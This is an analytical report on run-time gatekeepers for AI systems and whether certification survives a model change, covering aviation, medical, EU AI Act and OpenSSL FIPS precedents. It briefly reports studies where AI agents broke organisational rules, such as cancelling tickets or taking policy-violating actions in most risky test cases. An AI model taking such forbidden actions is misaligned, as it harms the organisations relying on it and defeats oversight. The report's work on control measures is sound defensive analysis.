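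Fixed rules can even improve an agent's performance. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a ticket against the airline's rules. The command works, so the agent gets no warning, but the booking is now wrong and the task has failed. A gate that refuses the cancellation keeps the booking intact and prompts the agent to try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this effect in agents that use software tools. *NOMOS* also found higher task success in the domain where breaking a rule damaged the records used for scoring.

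*Reason Less, Verify More* limits this claim to cases where three conditions hold. The gate must be able to tell from the system's records whether an action breaks a rule, the tool must otherwise allow the forbidden action, and the tasks must sometimes lead the agent to attempt it. The last condition depends partly on the model. A stronger model may break the rule so rarely that the gate no longer improves its results, although the gate still blocks any violation. An institution comparing two models should test both behind the gate, because a weak model may gain more from it than a strong one.

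Rules in a prompt carry over to a new model much less reliably. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks where an ordinary-looking action would break an organisation's rules. The agents broke the rules in 286 of 300 risky cases when the prompt left them out, and in 122 when it included general rules. With those general rules, GPT-5.4 nano still committed violations in 51 of its 60 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 15. The test was hard because the agents lacked some of the facts they needed to apply the rules, but it shows how much a company's protection could change with its model if the rules existed only in the prompt.

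Some policy layers are hard to add to an existing agent. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from influencing what an agent does next, requires changes to the agent's internal structure and affects how useful the agent is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and tests it with five models from different families, so its conclusions are less likely to hold for only one model. It also warns that other researchers may need access to the same model versions to reproduce its results exactly. Institutions have the same difficulty, because once a supplier retires a model, nobody can run it on a new test to compare it with its successor.

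### What remains of the switching cost

In the break-even formula, a gatekeeper lowers the cost of a model change from V to v by removing repeated safety approvals. The remaining cost, v, covers work on code, prompts and tests, including tests of anything the specification leaves to the model. A gatekeeper can also make it safe to try a new model on real equipment early, as the Air Force did.

Kim's study of open-source projects gives an idea of how much coding a change of model takes. Gatekeepers mostly surround agents, which take more effort to move than simple applications do. The median change for an agent application affected 5 files and 63 lines, about ten times as many lines as for an application that only sent prompts. The median for applications that searched a company's documents was 155 lines. In a smaller sample that Kim checked by hand, the medians for agents, document search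 and fine-tuned models ranged from 224 to 411 lines. Fine-tuned models need the most work because their extra training doesn't carry over to a new base model, and a gatekeeper doesn't change that.

Only 16% of the changes included a test file, so these counts are weak evidence of how much effort testing takes. Casey and colleagues explain that a new model is difficult to test fairly because even a good one can look bad with a prompt written for its predecessor. But the old model gives developers a standard for acceptable quality, which they didn't have when they first built the product.

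Tursio's procedure in *Prompt Migration* shows what the work involves:

1. Run a set of test tasks on the new model and find the ones that fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks and repeat until they all pass.
3. Run regression tests to check that the customers' current work still succeeds.
4. If something fails, add it to the test tasks and start again.

At the third step, a team with a gatekeeper could also run the old and new models on the same recorded situations and compare how many legitimate proposals the gatekeeper refuses from each. This would reveal a model that does well on ordinary tests but keeps submitting proposals in a form the interface rejects.

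A gatekeeper wouldn't have removed the couple of weeks that this routine takes Tursio, so its value depends on how long safety approval would otherwise take. One contractor's estimate for the Pentagon starts at a year. If an institution needed that year plus two weeks for prompts and tests, a gatekeeper that made a new approval unnecessary would remove about 96% of the delay. For a company whose safety review takes two weeks, it would remove half. These figures come from very different organisations and measure time instead of money, so they are only a rough guide.

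In the earlier cost example, V was 100, one gatekeeper version cost 400, and the institution changed its model ten times. If v is 4, the institution saves 560 units. If v is 50, it saves 100, and a second gatekeeper version would turn that into a loss of 300. The case for a gatekeeper is therefore strongest where safety approval is slow and expensive, and it weakens as more of the work goes into making the new model perform well.

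Unnecessary refusals add a cost that v doesn't include, because they continue after the change is complete. Suppose the payments company makes 400 payments a day, and the gatekeeper refuses 1% of the old agent's legitimate proposals but 6% of the new one's. Clerks must then handle 20 more payments a day, which takes more than three hours at ten minutes each. If a better prompt solves the problem, the company pays for it once as part of changing the model. If the new agent's proposals are sound and the form is too restrictive, the company must change the gatekeeper or keep paying the clerks.

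## Whether certification survives a change of model

In the break-even formula, a gatekeeper pays for itself because a new model no longer needs a full safety approval. That saving depends on the authority that grants the approval. An aviation regulator may accept the proof that a gatekeeper blocks every unsafe command and still ask how the vendor developed the new model.

Aviation has the most detailed standards for gatekeepers. US medical-device law lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance, and the EU AI Act has a general rule on modifications. These regimes differ in what the authority approves and which changes require a new assessment. Their rules for AI are all recent, whereas validation of cryptographic modules goes back decades.

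### ASTM's standard for run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call the combination of a gatekeeper and a fallback "run-time assurance." *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

The main standard is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. Its second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is meant for drones but may also suit crewed aircraft. The wrapped model is its "complex function", the fallback is its "recovery function", and a safety monitor and a switch act as the gatekeeper. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The complex function can be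 a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a car component that never went through aviation's development process.

ASTM lists rapid redesign of the complex function, during and after initial certification, as one of the benefits of this approach. The 2021 edition allows upgrades after certification "to minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval". A vendor may still need some re-approval, so it is not entirely free to replace the function.

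In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the reasoning for the standard's second edition while it was still a draft. They require the gatekeeper to be able to detect misbehaviour, and the fallback to be able to keep the aircraft safe, in every condition in which the complex function will operate. Engineers must close any gap in this coverage or forbid the aircraft to operate in those conditions. Suppose a drone's gatekeeper and fallback cover speeds up to 60 km/h. A new autopilot that flies at 80 km/h would need that coverage extended, unless the vendor limited the autopilot to 60.

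Some monitors check the complex function directly, while others check only the aircraft's behaviour. The German Aerospace Center's cargo drone project, ALAADy, uses the second method. Its gatekeeper ends the flight if the drone crosses a geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps it away from populated areas. Because the check depends on the drone's position, it works the same way with any autopilot.

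A software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed a bolder example, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. The model may change between takeoff and landing, so the safety argument can't depend on a fixed version. The gatekeeper keeps the aircraft within safe limits, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The example is an illustration in the standard's appendices, not an approved product.

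Nagarajan and colleagues also note that a vendor needn't treat the complex function as a black box. If the function's developers have already done some of the work that aviation standards require, the vendor may receive partial credit for it. This could make the first approval easier but later changes harder, because if the approval relied on model A's development records, switching to model B would require corresponding records for B.

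An ASTM standard has legal weight only if an aviation authority accepts it. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA accepted a different ASTM standard, F3264-25, as a means of complying with 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes, but declined to accept some provisions for every aircraft. Manufacturers can also propose other methods. ASTM's aim of minimal re-approval likewise doesn't bind the authority that handles a vendor's application.

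### Why the wrapped model keeps some duties

Civil aviation grades development rigour from level E to level A, the level for the most critical functions. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how designers divide these levels between an AI function and the parts that guard it.

An AI model without a monitor has to meet the whole safety requirement itself. Fenn and colleagues consider this unlikely to be acceptable except where safety requirements are minimal, because engineers have no widely accepted way to determine how often a machine learning component fails. If designers add a monitor, they can put more of the burden on that simpler program. A typical division gives the monitor level A and the monitored function level C.

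Level C still involves a lot of work. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A and 62 at level C, although level A demands more thorough testing and more independent checks. According to Fenn and colleagues, current practice imposes three conditions when the gatekeeper and fallback are at level A:

1. The AI function must reach at least level C.
2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the AI function, under all operating conditions.
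3. No failure of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail.

Isolating the monitor from the AI function may prevent the function from disrupting it. Fenn and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI functions can meet the other two conditions.

How hard it is to detect every failure depends on what counts as a failure. If a failure is any command that would take the aircraft outside its safe region, an exact gatekeeper can detect every one, whichever model issues the command. But a camera model might mistake a taxiway for a runway, and the resulting commands might stay within every limit on speed, height and position. To catch that failure, the gatekeeper would need its own way to recognise a runway.

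Designers can also take credit for a safeguard only once. If they have already lowered the level of a whole flight-control system because the aircraft has an independent backup, they can't lower the level of the AI function inside it again on the grounds that it has a monitor.

A vendor that replaces model A therefore has to produce level C evidence for model B, even if the gatekeeper hasn't changed. In the earlier cost example, level C work costing 40 units per model change would cancel the gatekeeper's entire saving.

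ASTM is more permissive because it allows a complex function without conventional development evidence. The difference may matter little for a small drone over farmland, whose safety assessment might not call for level A. For an airliner, it could determine whether a vendor can use a model whose developer won't disclose how they built it.

### Gatekeepers that depend on the old model

A vendor may also have to change the gatekeeper, because several of the designs that Fenn and colleagues examine contain information about the particular model they guard.

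Some monitors use a separate sensor to detect conditions in which the model performs badly. If a camera model learned from pictures taken in clear weather, the monitor can hand control to a fallback system in fog. A replacement model might cope well with fog but badly with low sun. The old monitor would then interrupt it unnecessarily in fog and fail to interrupt it when the sun is low. Other monitors look for inputs unlike the model's training data. Many of these are themselves machine learning systems, and a new model with different training data would probably need a new monitor.

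Another design corrects the output of a network that draws boxes around obstacles in camera images. A box may cover only part of an obstacle, so a second program enlarges every box by a factor based on how accurately the network located objects during training. The designers proved that the enlarged box contains the whole of any correctly detected object if the network is at least as accurate as it was in training. The proof still holds when the vendor changes the network, but the factor may be wrong for the new one. The correction also does not help when the network misses an obstacle, because there is no box to enlarge.

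Data preparation can also create a dependency. Many AI models come with conventional software that rescales or filters sensor readings. Fenn and colleagues warn that if the monitor uses the same prepared readings, this software would need the monitor's level of assurance. Sharing the software would also make the model harder to replace, because a new model with different preparation software would change what the monitor receives.

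In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want engineers to write contracts for the interface between a neural network and the rest of the system. The contracts would cover things such as units, uncertainty and the conditions in which the network is reliable. They say these contracts should "co-evolve with the model", its training data and the evidence from its use. They list certification over a system's lifetime as an unsolved research problem.

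This advice applies where the rest of the system relies on what the model reports about the world. It doesn't undermine a gatekeeper that only limits commands, such as a geofence. A vendor that follows the advice may have to revise the interface for each new model. In assume-guarantee terms, the new model's contract may not refine the old one, so the proof for the whole system has to be rechecked.

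### Europe's unfinished aviation rules

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main product will be a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. It is now due on 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, and was still a draft in late October. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Until the standard is finished, vendors can't rely on it to decide how much to repeat when they change a model.

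Earlier work also paid little attention to changes after approval. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) considered only models that finish learning before they enter service, and covered maintainability only marginally. They chose these frozen models as a reasonable first step, but replacing one frozen model with another remains a separate problem.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed the following March. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and would make a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human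 user may not be present. Some applicants don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies its earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for a particular certification project.

In a paper for an international conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies reasoning much like the case for gatekeepers to the AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool whose output people rely on in safety-related work needs qualification, a formal check of its suitability, but it may not if someone fully and independently verifies that output. This principle covers tools such as software for analysing maintenance data. EASA doesn't extend it to a model that controls an aircraft behind a gatekeeper.

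For AI systems in general, EASA wants evidence about how developers selected and labelled the training data, because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". A new model has its own data and learning process. EASA also expects evidence about change management, and notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. Under this approach, a gatekeeper could reduce the risk that the evidence must address, but the vendor would probably still have to submit evidence about the model.

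Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that guidance in aviation, nuclear power and space is converging on an independent run-time check for AI. They work for a company that sells such a system, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They acknowledge that the documents range from research papers to a proposed rule and "are not one certification regime". Even if all the documents call for a gatekeeper, a replacement AI model might still have to be assessed.

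### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves a medical device, including its software, for an intended use. Manufacturers of moderate-risk devices usually apply through a procedure called a 510(k). Under the FDA's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017), a software change generally needs a new application if it creates a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, requires a new or altered control for such a risk, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

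An unchanged gatekeeper helps a manufacturer argue that a new model creates no uncontrolled risk, but it doesn't show whether the model will treat patients as well as the old one. The FDA regulates effectiveness as well as safety, so a proof of safety alone can't replace its assessment.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software calls for three parts:

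- a description of each planned modification;
- a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, testing it against acceptance criteria and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. It can't use the plan to release a model that fails the tests. It generally has to return to the FDA to change the plan itself.

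The law refers to "changes" without distinguishing retraining from replacement, so it doesn't rule out a whole new model. However, the FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A company already developing a replacement model could describe it, specify the test data and set the required results. A plan to install whichever model its supplier releases next would probably be too vague. A company that rents a general-purpose model also couldn't write a protocol for training that it doesn't control.

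### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of electricity. The requirements include risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets these requirements.

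Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

A provider with an unchanged gatekeeper could argue that a new model doesn't affect compliance. The argument is persuasive for the risks the gatekeeper controls, but the Act also has requirements for training data and accuracy, and a new model comes with different training data and may be less accurate. The outcome may depend on whether a change "affects" compliance whenever the provider needs new evidence, or only when the system might no longer comply. The Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't settle this. Article 96 directs the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the rules on substantial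 modification.

For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, Article 43(4) also makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Replacing one frozen model with another doesn't obviously qualify. The provider might instead rely on Article 3(23), under which a change planned in the initial assessment isn't a substantial modification. An opponent could reply that, on this reading, lawmakers had little reason to write a separate exception for learning systems.

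A new assessment may be less burdensome than the term suggests. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including electricity supply, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body is involved mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check under other EU law.

The Act may discourage institutions from changing the model themselves. Under Article 25, an institution that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An institution that buys a system and installs another company's model could therefore become responsible for the documentation and conformity assessment. Even if a gatekeeper makes the change technically easy, the institution might be unwilling to accept that responsibility.

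The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Omnibus, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Article 111 generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Switching to a new model could end that exemption, which gives some institutions a reason to keep the old one.

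The Act applies to aviation only indirectly. EASA describes its first proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains the requirements for high-risk systems. The rule on new assessments and its exception for planned changes are in Section 5. EASA would therefore have to provide its own rule for planned changes of model.

### Replacing model A with model B

Suppose a vendor replaces model A with model B and leaves the gatekeeper and fallback unchanged. The table compares a drone autopilot, an insulin controller sold in the United States and a high-risk grid-balancing system sold in the EU.

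| | Drone autopilot | Insulin controller | Grid-balancing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | The aircraft system, including its gatekeeper | The device, for its intended use | The AI system, for its intended purpose |
| Reasons for a new assessment | Operation outside the gatekeeper's coverage, or an approval that relied on evidence about model A | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose |
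| What the vendor may change freely | Possibly the model, if the authority accepts ASTM's approach | Changes within an authorised plan, and minor changes | Planned changes, and changes that don't affect compliance |

The drone vendor has the strongest case if its gatekeeper is a geofence and model B flies under the same conditions as model A. But the authority might ask how often the new model triggers the fallback. Suppose the fallback is a parachute that fails once in 1,000 uses. If model A triggers it once in 1,000 flights, a flight has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a failed parachute landing. If model B triggers it once in 50 flights, the risk is 20 times higher, even though the gatekeeper works correctly every time. Fenn and colleagues also say that designers must consider how often the fallback is used. A safety argument can cover any model only if it assumes the highest possible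 frequency, or if the gatekeeper grounds the drone after too many interventions.

The insulin controller's gatekeeper might limit the hourly dose and stop delivery when the patient's blood sugar is low. These rules protect against an overdose from either model. Model B could still give too little insulin, which can also be dangerous, and the gatekeeper can't correct this by blocking commands. The vendor would need a new application unless its plan already covered the replacement. It is unclear whether the FDA would authorise a plan for an entirely new model, and its decision would probably depend on how precisely the vendor could describe and test the model.

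The grid vendor could argue that the gatekeeper keeps every line within its rated load, so model B doesn't affect compliance. It would still have to update the technical documentation and explain the new training data. Its argument would be stronger if it had planned the replacement in the initial assessment, but it is uncertain whether the Act allows this for a frozen model.

The grid vendor might even argue that the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to the balancing model. The Act defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property. If the gatekeeper blocks every dangerous instruction, a failure of the model might not endanger anyone. The gatekeeper would then have removed the need for any conformity assessment of the model. The Act's text doesn't settle the question, and a regulator could answer that repeated refusals might leave the grid short of power,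 or that the gatekeeper and model form a single AI system.

### Approvals so far

None of these standards, rules and papers reports an approval that waived or reduced reassessment of a new AI model because the system had a gatekeeper. Nagarajan and colleagues' examples are a proposed learning autopilot, an experimental aircraft with a safety pilot, and a feasibility study for cargo drones. The X-62A changed agents often, but it was a test aircraft with a pilot ready to take over.

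The US military uses a gatekeeper called Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* counts it as a success for cooperation between people and automation, but neither Auto GCAS nor the similar system that prevents collisions between aircraft uses machine learning. The unverified controller in Auto GCAS is the pilot. An air force can change pilots without recertifying the system, but each pilot has to qualify separately, much as Fenn and colleagues expect a wrapped model to meet level C.

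Insulin pumps provide a closer precedent for replacing one part of an approved system. In 2019, the FDA created categories for pumps and dosing controllers that can work with compatible devices from other manufacturers. Companies can combine separately authorised components without seeking approval for each complete system. If a company replaces the controller, the pump does not need new authorisation, but the new controller's manufacturer must still show that it works and get it authorised.

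## A precedent from cryptography: certified modules that held back upgrades

Encryption software is an older precedent than interchangeable insulin pumps. Since 2006, suppliers have used a certified module from OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, in products whose other parts keep changing. Brych (2015), in *Importance of Open Source to the Cryptographic Module Community*, counted about 7 million web servers that used the library.

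The module encrypts data and generates the keys. Like a gatekeeper, it is a fixed, certified part surrounded by software that its developers want to improve, though it doesn't approve or refuse anything. This arrangement mostly worked for ten years, but then the certified module kept some users on an old release.

### Validation under FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which can be chips, devices or software. An accredited laboratory tests a module and reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reviews the report with its Canadian counterpart and issues a certificate. The certificate lists the version that passed and the systems the laboratory tested it on.

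All US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext". A company that sells to agencies therefore can't offer a better but unvalidated module in place of a validated one. Allison points out in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the requirement also reaches defence contractors.

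A supplier can put a validated module inside another product without a new certificate, as long as it doesn't alter the module. Supporters of gatekeepers want something very close to this from regulators. But NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly, and that limit would also apply to a gatekeeper.

Validation relies on tests and review, so a validated module isn't "verified" in the sense of being mathematically proven correct. For example, according to Cryptsoft's copy of NIST's record, NIST validated an early OpenSSL module in February 2007. That November, it marked the module's random number generator and the signing functions that depended on it as non-compliant.

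### One module, several releases

Steve Marquess started the OpenSSL validation project in 2003, while working for the US Department of Defense, because commercial toolkits had become too expensive. Brych, who worked on the first certification, explains that the engineers separated the certified cryptographic code from the rest by putting it in its own branch and compiling it into a single file. They published a hash of that file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Anyone who built the module could compare fingerprints to confirm that they had the validated code.

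As long as nobody changed that branch, users could link the same module into new releases of the library, and OpenSSL's developers could fix bugs and add features everywhere else without asking NIST. Module 2.0, validated in 2012, was especially successful. According to the OpenSSL wiki's *FIPS modules*, it was free to use, and it and the copies that other companies validated covered more than 200 tested platforms.

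Each module worked with only some releases, though. When support for release 0.9.8 ended in December 2015, its users had to replace both the library and the module. That was inconvenient, but a validated successor was available.

OpenSSL's developers then rewrote much of the library for release 1.1 to remove old code and fix bugs, and module 2.0 no longer fitted the new structure. OpenSSL's 2015 post *FIPS 140-2* says that making them fit would have taken "contortions that don't belong in a cleaner and better OpenSSL". The developers could have kept the old structure so that the certified module still worked, but they chose the cleaner library, and users who needed validation couldn't upgrade to 1.1.

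| Library release | OpenSSL's validated module |
|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | 1.2.4 |
| 1.0.1 and 1.0.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 | None |
| 3.0 and later | Modules built from 3.0 and 3.1 releases |

According to the 2015 post, validating a new module would cost about a third of a million dollars, with "huge uncertainty", and take two or more years. The project had paid for earlier validations without knowing whether they would succeed, and had recovered the money when sponsors paid to add platforms. The post's writer was no longer willing to take that risk.

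Money wasn't the only obstacle. Several software companies were willing to pay if they first got their own validation, with exclusive use for a limited time. OpenSSL came close to signing such a deal, but concluded that new NIST practices had made it impractical for unrelated sponsors to share one validation. Brych reports that OpenSSL turned down offers of funding. According to the post, the project couldn't justify spending its limited staff time on private validations for a handful of US vendors.

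The break-even formula assumes that an institution can get a new version certified whenever it wants by paying a price, G. OpenSSL's users also needed a project willing to do the work, other sponsors and a cooperative authority, and they might have waited two years and received nothing.

### The gap after December 2019

OpenSSL announced a new validation effort in July 2016, but the new module was for release 3.0, which didn't exist yet. It would not work with 1.1.0 or 1.1.1. Public support for 1.0.2, the last release that worked with module 2.0, ended on 31 December 2019.

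NIST's *Certificate #4282* dates the initial validation to 23 August 2022, and OpenSSL announced it the next day. From the start of 2020 until that validation, OpenSSL had no validated module that worked with a publicly supported release of its own library. The gap lasted 966 days, or about two years and eight months.

The people caught in this gap were those who needed validation and relied on OpenSSL's own module. They had three main options:

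- They could stay on release 1.0.2 and pay for security fixes. OpenSSL still offered this when it announced the new certificate.
- They could move to release 1.1 and give up validated encryption, which a federal agency couldn't accept.
- They could adapt and validate a module themselves. Brych warned that many vendors had no cryptographic developers, and that changing a code base of more than 500,000 lines was very risky.

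Large suppliers could manage the third option. The sec-certs database lists certificates from December 2020 and March 2021, in the middle of the gap, for Red Hat's own OpenSSL module. Red Hat's customers may hardly have noticed the gap, and the burden probably fell on smaller suppliers.

Some users stayed on the old release long after public support ended. OpenSSL (2025) issued version 1.0.2zm in September 2025, more than five years later, so somebody still wanted fixes. This doesn't show how many users stayed because of the certificate, since people keep old software for many other reasons.

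The long gap required both an incompatible interface and slow validation. If release 1.1 had kept the interface that module 2.0 needed, users could have upgraded with the old certificate. If validation had taken two months, OpenSSL could have certified a new module soon after the rewrite. Frozen design rules and certificates, which critics of gatekeepers list as separate mechanisms, made each other worse here.

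Module 2.0 would eventually have needed a successor even if the software around it hadn't changed. In July 2015, NIST published a draft rule that would phase out some older key-agreement methods in 2018, and Brych noted that the module didn't fully comply.

### How OpenSSL separated the module

In OpenSSL 3, the validated code is a provider, a module that the library loads at runtime. More importantly, OpenSSL promises to keep a validated module compatible with every supported release from 3.0 onwards, including future major versions, for as long as it supports the module. A user can therefore keep a module built from release 3.1.2 while upgrading the library to 4.0. Module 2.0 had also worked with more than one release, but nobody had promised that it would work with the next.

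The promise means developers can't restructure the library again in a way that breaks the provider. OpenSSL has accepted that fixed design rule in exchange for being free to change everything behind it.

OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 security flaws from the release of the 3.1.2 module to mid-2026. Six were inside the certified code's boundary, and one of those affected only the 3.6 module. Users could fix the other 51, or 89%, by installing a new library, without losing the certificate.

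Flaws inside the boundary are harder to deal with. One lets an attacker learn about the key used for a certain kind of signature from small differences in timing. OpenSSL's workaround is to avoid making such signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre, which might be impossible for a cloud company.

The second repair deals with such flaws by adding a corrected version to an existing certificate. Certificate #4282 at first covered only OpenSSL version 3.0.0. On a mailing list, a user named Tom.III asked whether that module was suitable for use with the then-current release, 3.0.7, given the security fixes made since. NIST's record lists four updates to the certificate between March 2023 and July 2024, one of which added version 3.0.8, which repaired two flaws inside the module. Updating a certificate avoids a completely new validation, but NIST still has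 to accept each update.

Full validation remains slow. OpenSSL began validating its 3.1.2 module in 2022 and received the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). After laboratory testing, it submitted a module from release 3.5.4 in October 2025 and still listed it as under review in 2026. OpenSSL aims to have at least two validated modules at any time so that users always have one to move to. Once a library release reaches the end of its life, fixes for its module come only through the company's support services, although the original code is free.

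NIST hopes to shorten the process by automating it. Its server already tests cryptographic algorithms automatically, and a supplier can run those tests on every release. Automated validation of whole modules is less advanced. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* describes a demonstration server that went live by May 2025 and a conference session in April 2026 on how to put the system into use. Suppliers can't yet count on the system to remove the delay.

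### The deadline of September 2026

The standard has also changed. The US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 to replace FIPS 140-2, and NIST began accepting modules for it in September 2020. Certificates under the old standard were due to move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026 (one table in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives 22 September). They have since moved, and NIST's *Certificate #4811*, which covers OpenSSL's 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 modules, now has historical status "due to sunsetting".

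NIST supports the continued use of historical modules in existing systems, but agencies should no longer choose them for new ones. OpenSSL's 3.0 module, which took so long to arrive, was therefore an option for new systems for little more than four years.

Suppliers had seven years' notice of the new standard, yet many were still waiting for certificates. In July 2026, FedRAMP, which reviews commercial cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules in active review and 234 in laboratory testing. It gave the total as 521, although the two figures add to 519.

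By 30 November, the review queue had fallen to 181 modules (NIST, 2026), 36% fewer than FedRAMP's July figure, though these counts don't separate approvals from withdrawals. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) showed another 226 modules in laboratory testing on 28 November.

Much of the delay can occur before NIST begins its review. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows that it spent 341 days in the queue, including 250 waiting for review to begin and 40 with the laboratory, which had to answer comments. One module isn't a fair sample, but it suggests that writing better code wouldn't always bring a certificate sooner.

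FedRAMP gave cloud companies three choices if their new module missed the deadline, and said it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the historical module, or install the new one before NIST had approved it. A company that makes the second or third choice must track it as an open risk.

### Patched or validated

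Agencies have to use validated modules, but they also have to repair known flaws in their software. When a flaw is in a validated module, the repaired version may not be certified yet, in which case the agency can't meet both requirements.

FedRAMP (2025) addressed this conflict in a policy approved that January. FedRAMP "generally prefers" a patched module without a certificate to a validated one with known flaws, but it allows exceptions, such as when a company has already made the flaw harmless by other means. A company that installs updates to a validated module must also keep evidence that its supplier submits each updated major version for validation within six months of release.

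FedRAMP's reasons are strong evidence that certification can hold back more than the certified part. Companies that stay on an old module to keep its certificate often have to keep old versions of other software that works with it. FedRAMP says this can increase the number of severe flaws across the whole operating system. Critics predict that gatekeepers will cause similar harm to the software around them.

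Under the newest rules, FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), the strength of the preference depends on the class of service. Companies may use validated modules or patched descendants of them in the two lowest classes, should use them in the third, and must use them in the highest. Even the highest class therefore accepts updates that NIST hasn't yet validated, if they descend from a module with an active certificate. However, under a note from October 2026, the old certificate doesn't cover an update that adds a new algorithm.

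Suppliers have responded in different ways. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes encryption software for Java and C#, began offering patched versions of its validated modules. It tells users they can install these as long as the cryptographic functions don't change. FedRAMP's policy went further and usually preferred the patch even if those functions did change. Chainguard, which sells secured software packages, obtained its own certificate for a module based on OpenSSL 3.4. In *Owning the boundary*, Ledkov and Hubbard say the company can now repair flaws inside the module without waiting for others. They work for Chainguard, but their reasoning matches what happened to OpenSSL's users after 2019.

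### What carries over to AI gatekeepers

OpenSSL's record supports both sides of the argument over gatekeepers. Separating a small certified part from the rest of a system lets developers change the rest often, as the 51 flaws outside the module's boundary show. This works as long as somebody keeps the interface compatible. An institution that buys a gatekeeper would do well to get a written promise about the interface, with a date, instead of assuming the next model will fit because the last three did.

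Regulators could also copy FedRAMP's treatment of updates. Suppose a programmer finds that the payments gatekeeper counts one kind of refund incorrectly, which could let the company exceed its £50,000 cap. The authority could let the company install the fix immediately and submit it for approval within six months. The specification hasn't changed, and the corrected program enforces it better than the certified one did.

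The precedent is less helpful when the specification changes. If the company adds a rule about payments to new suppliers, the update resembles a new algorithm, which FedRAMP excludes because nobody has ever validated it. AI gatekeepers will probably need new rules much more often than encryption modules need new algorithms.

Cryptographic specifications change slowly and on a timetable. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage quantum-vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years. Even a two-year certification would be far too slow for a bank that revises its fraud rules every three months, because the rules would have changed eight times by the time each certificate was issued.

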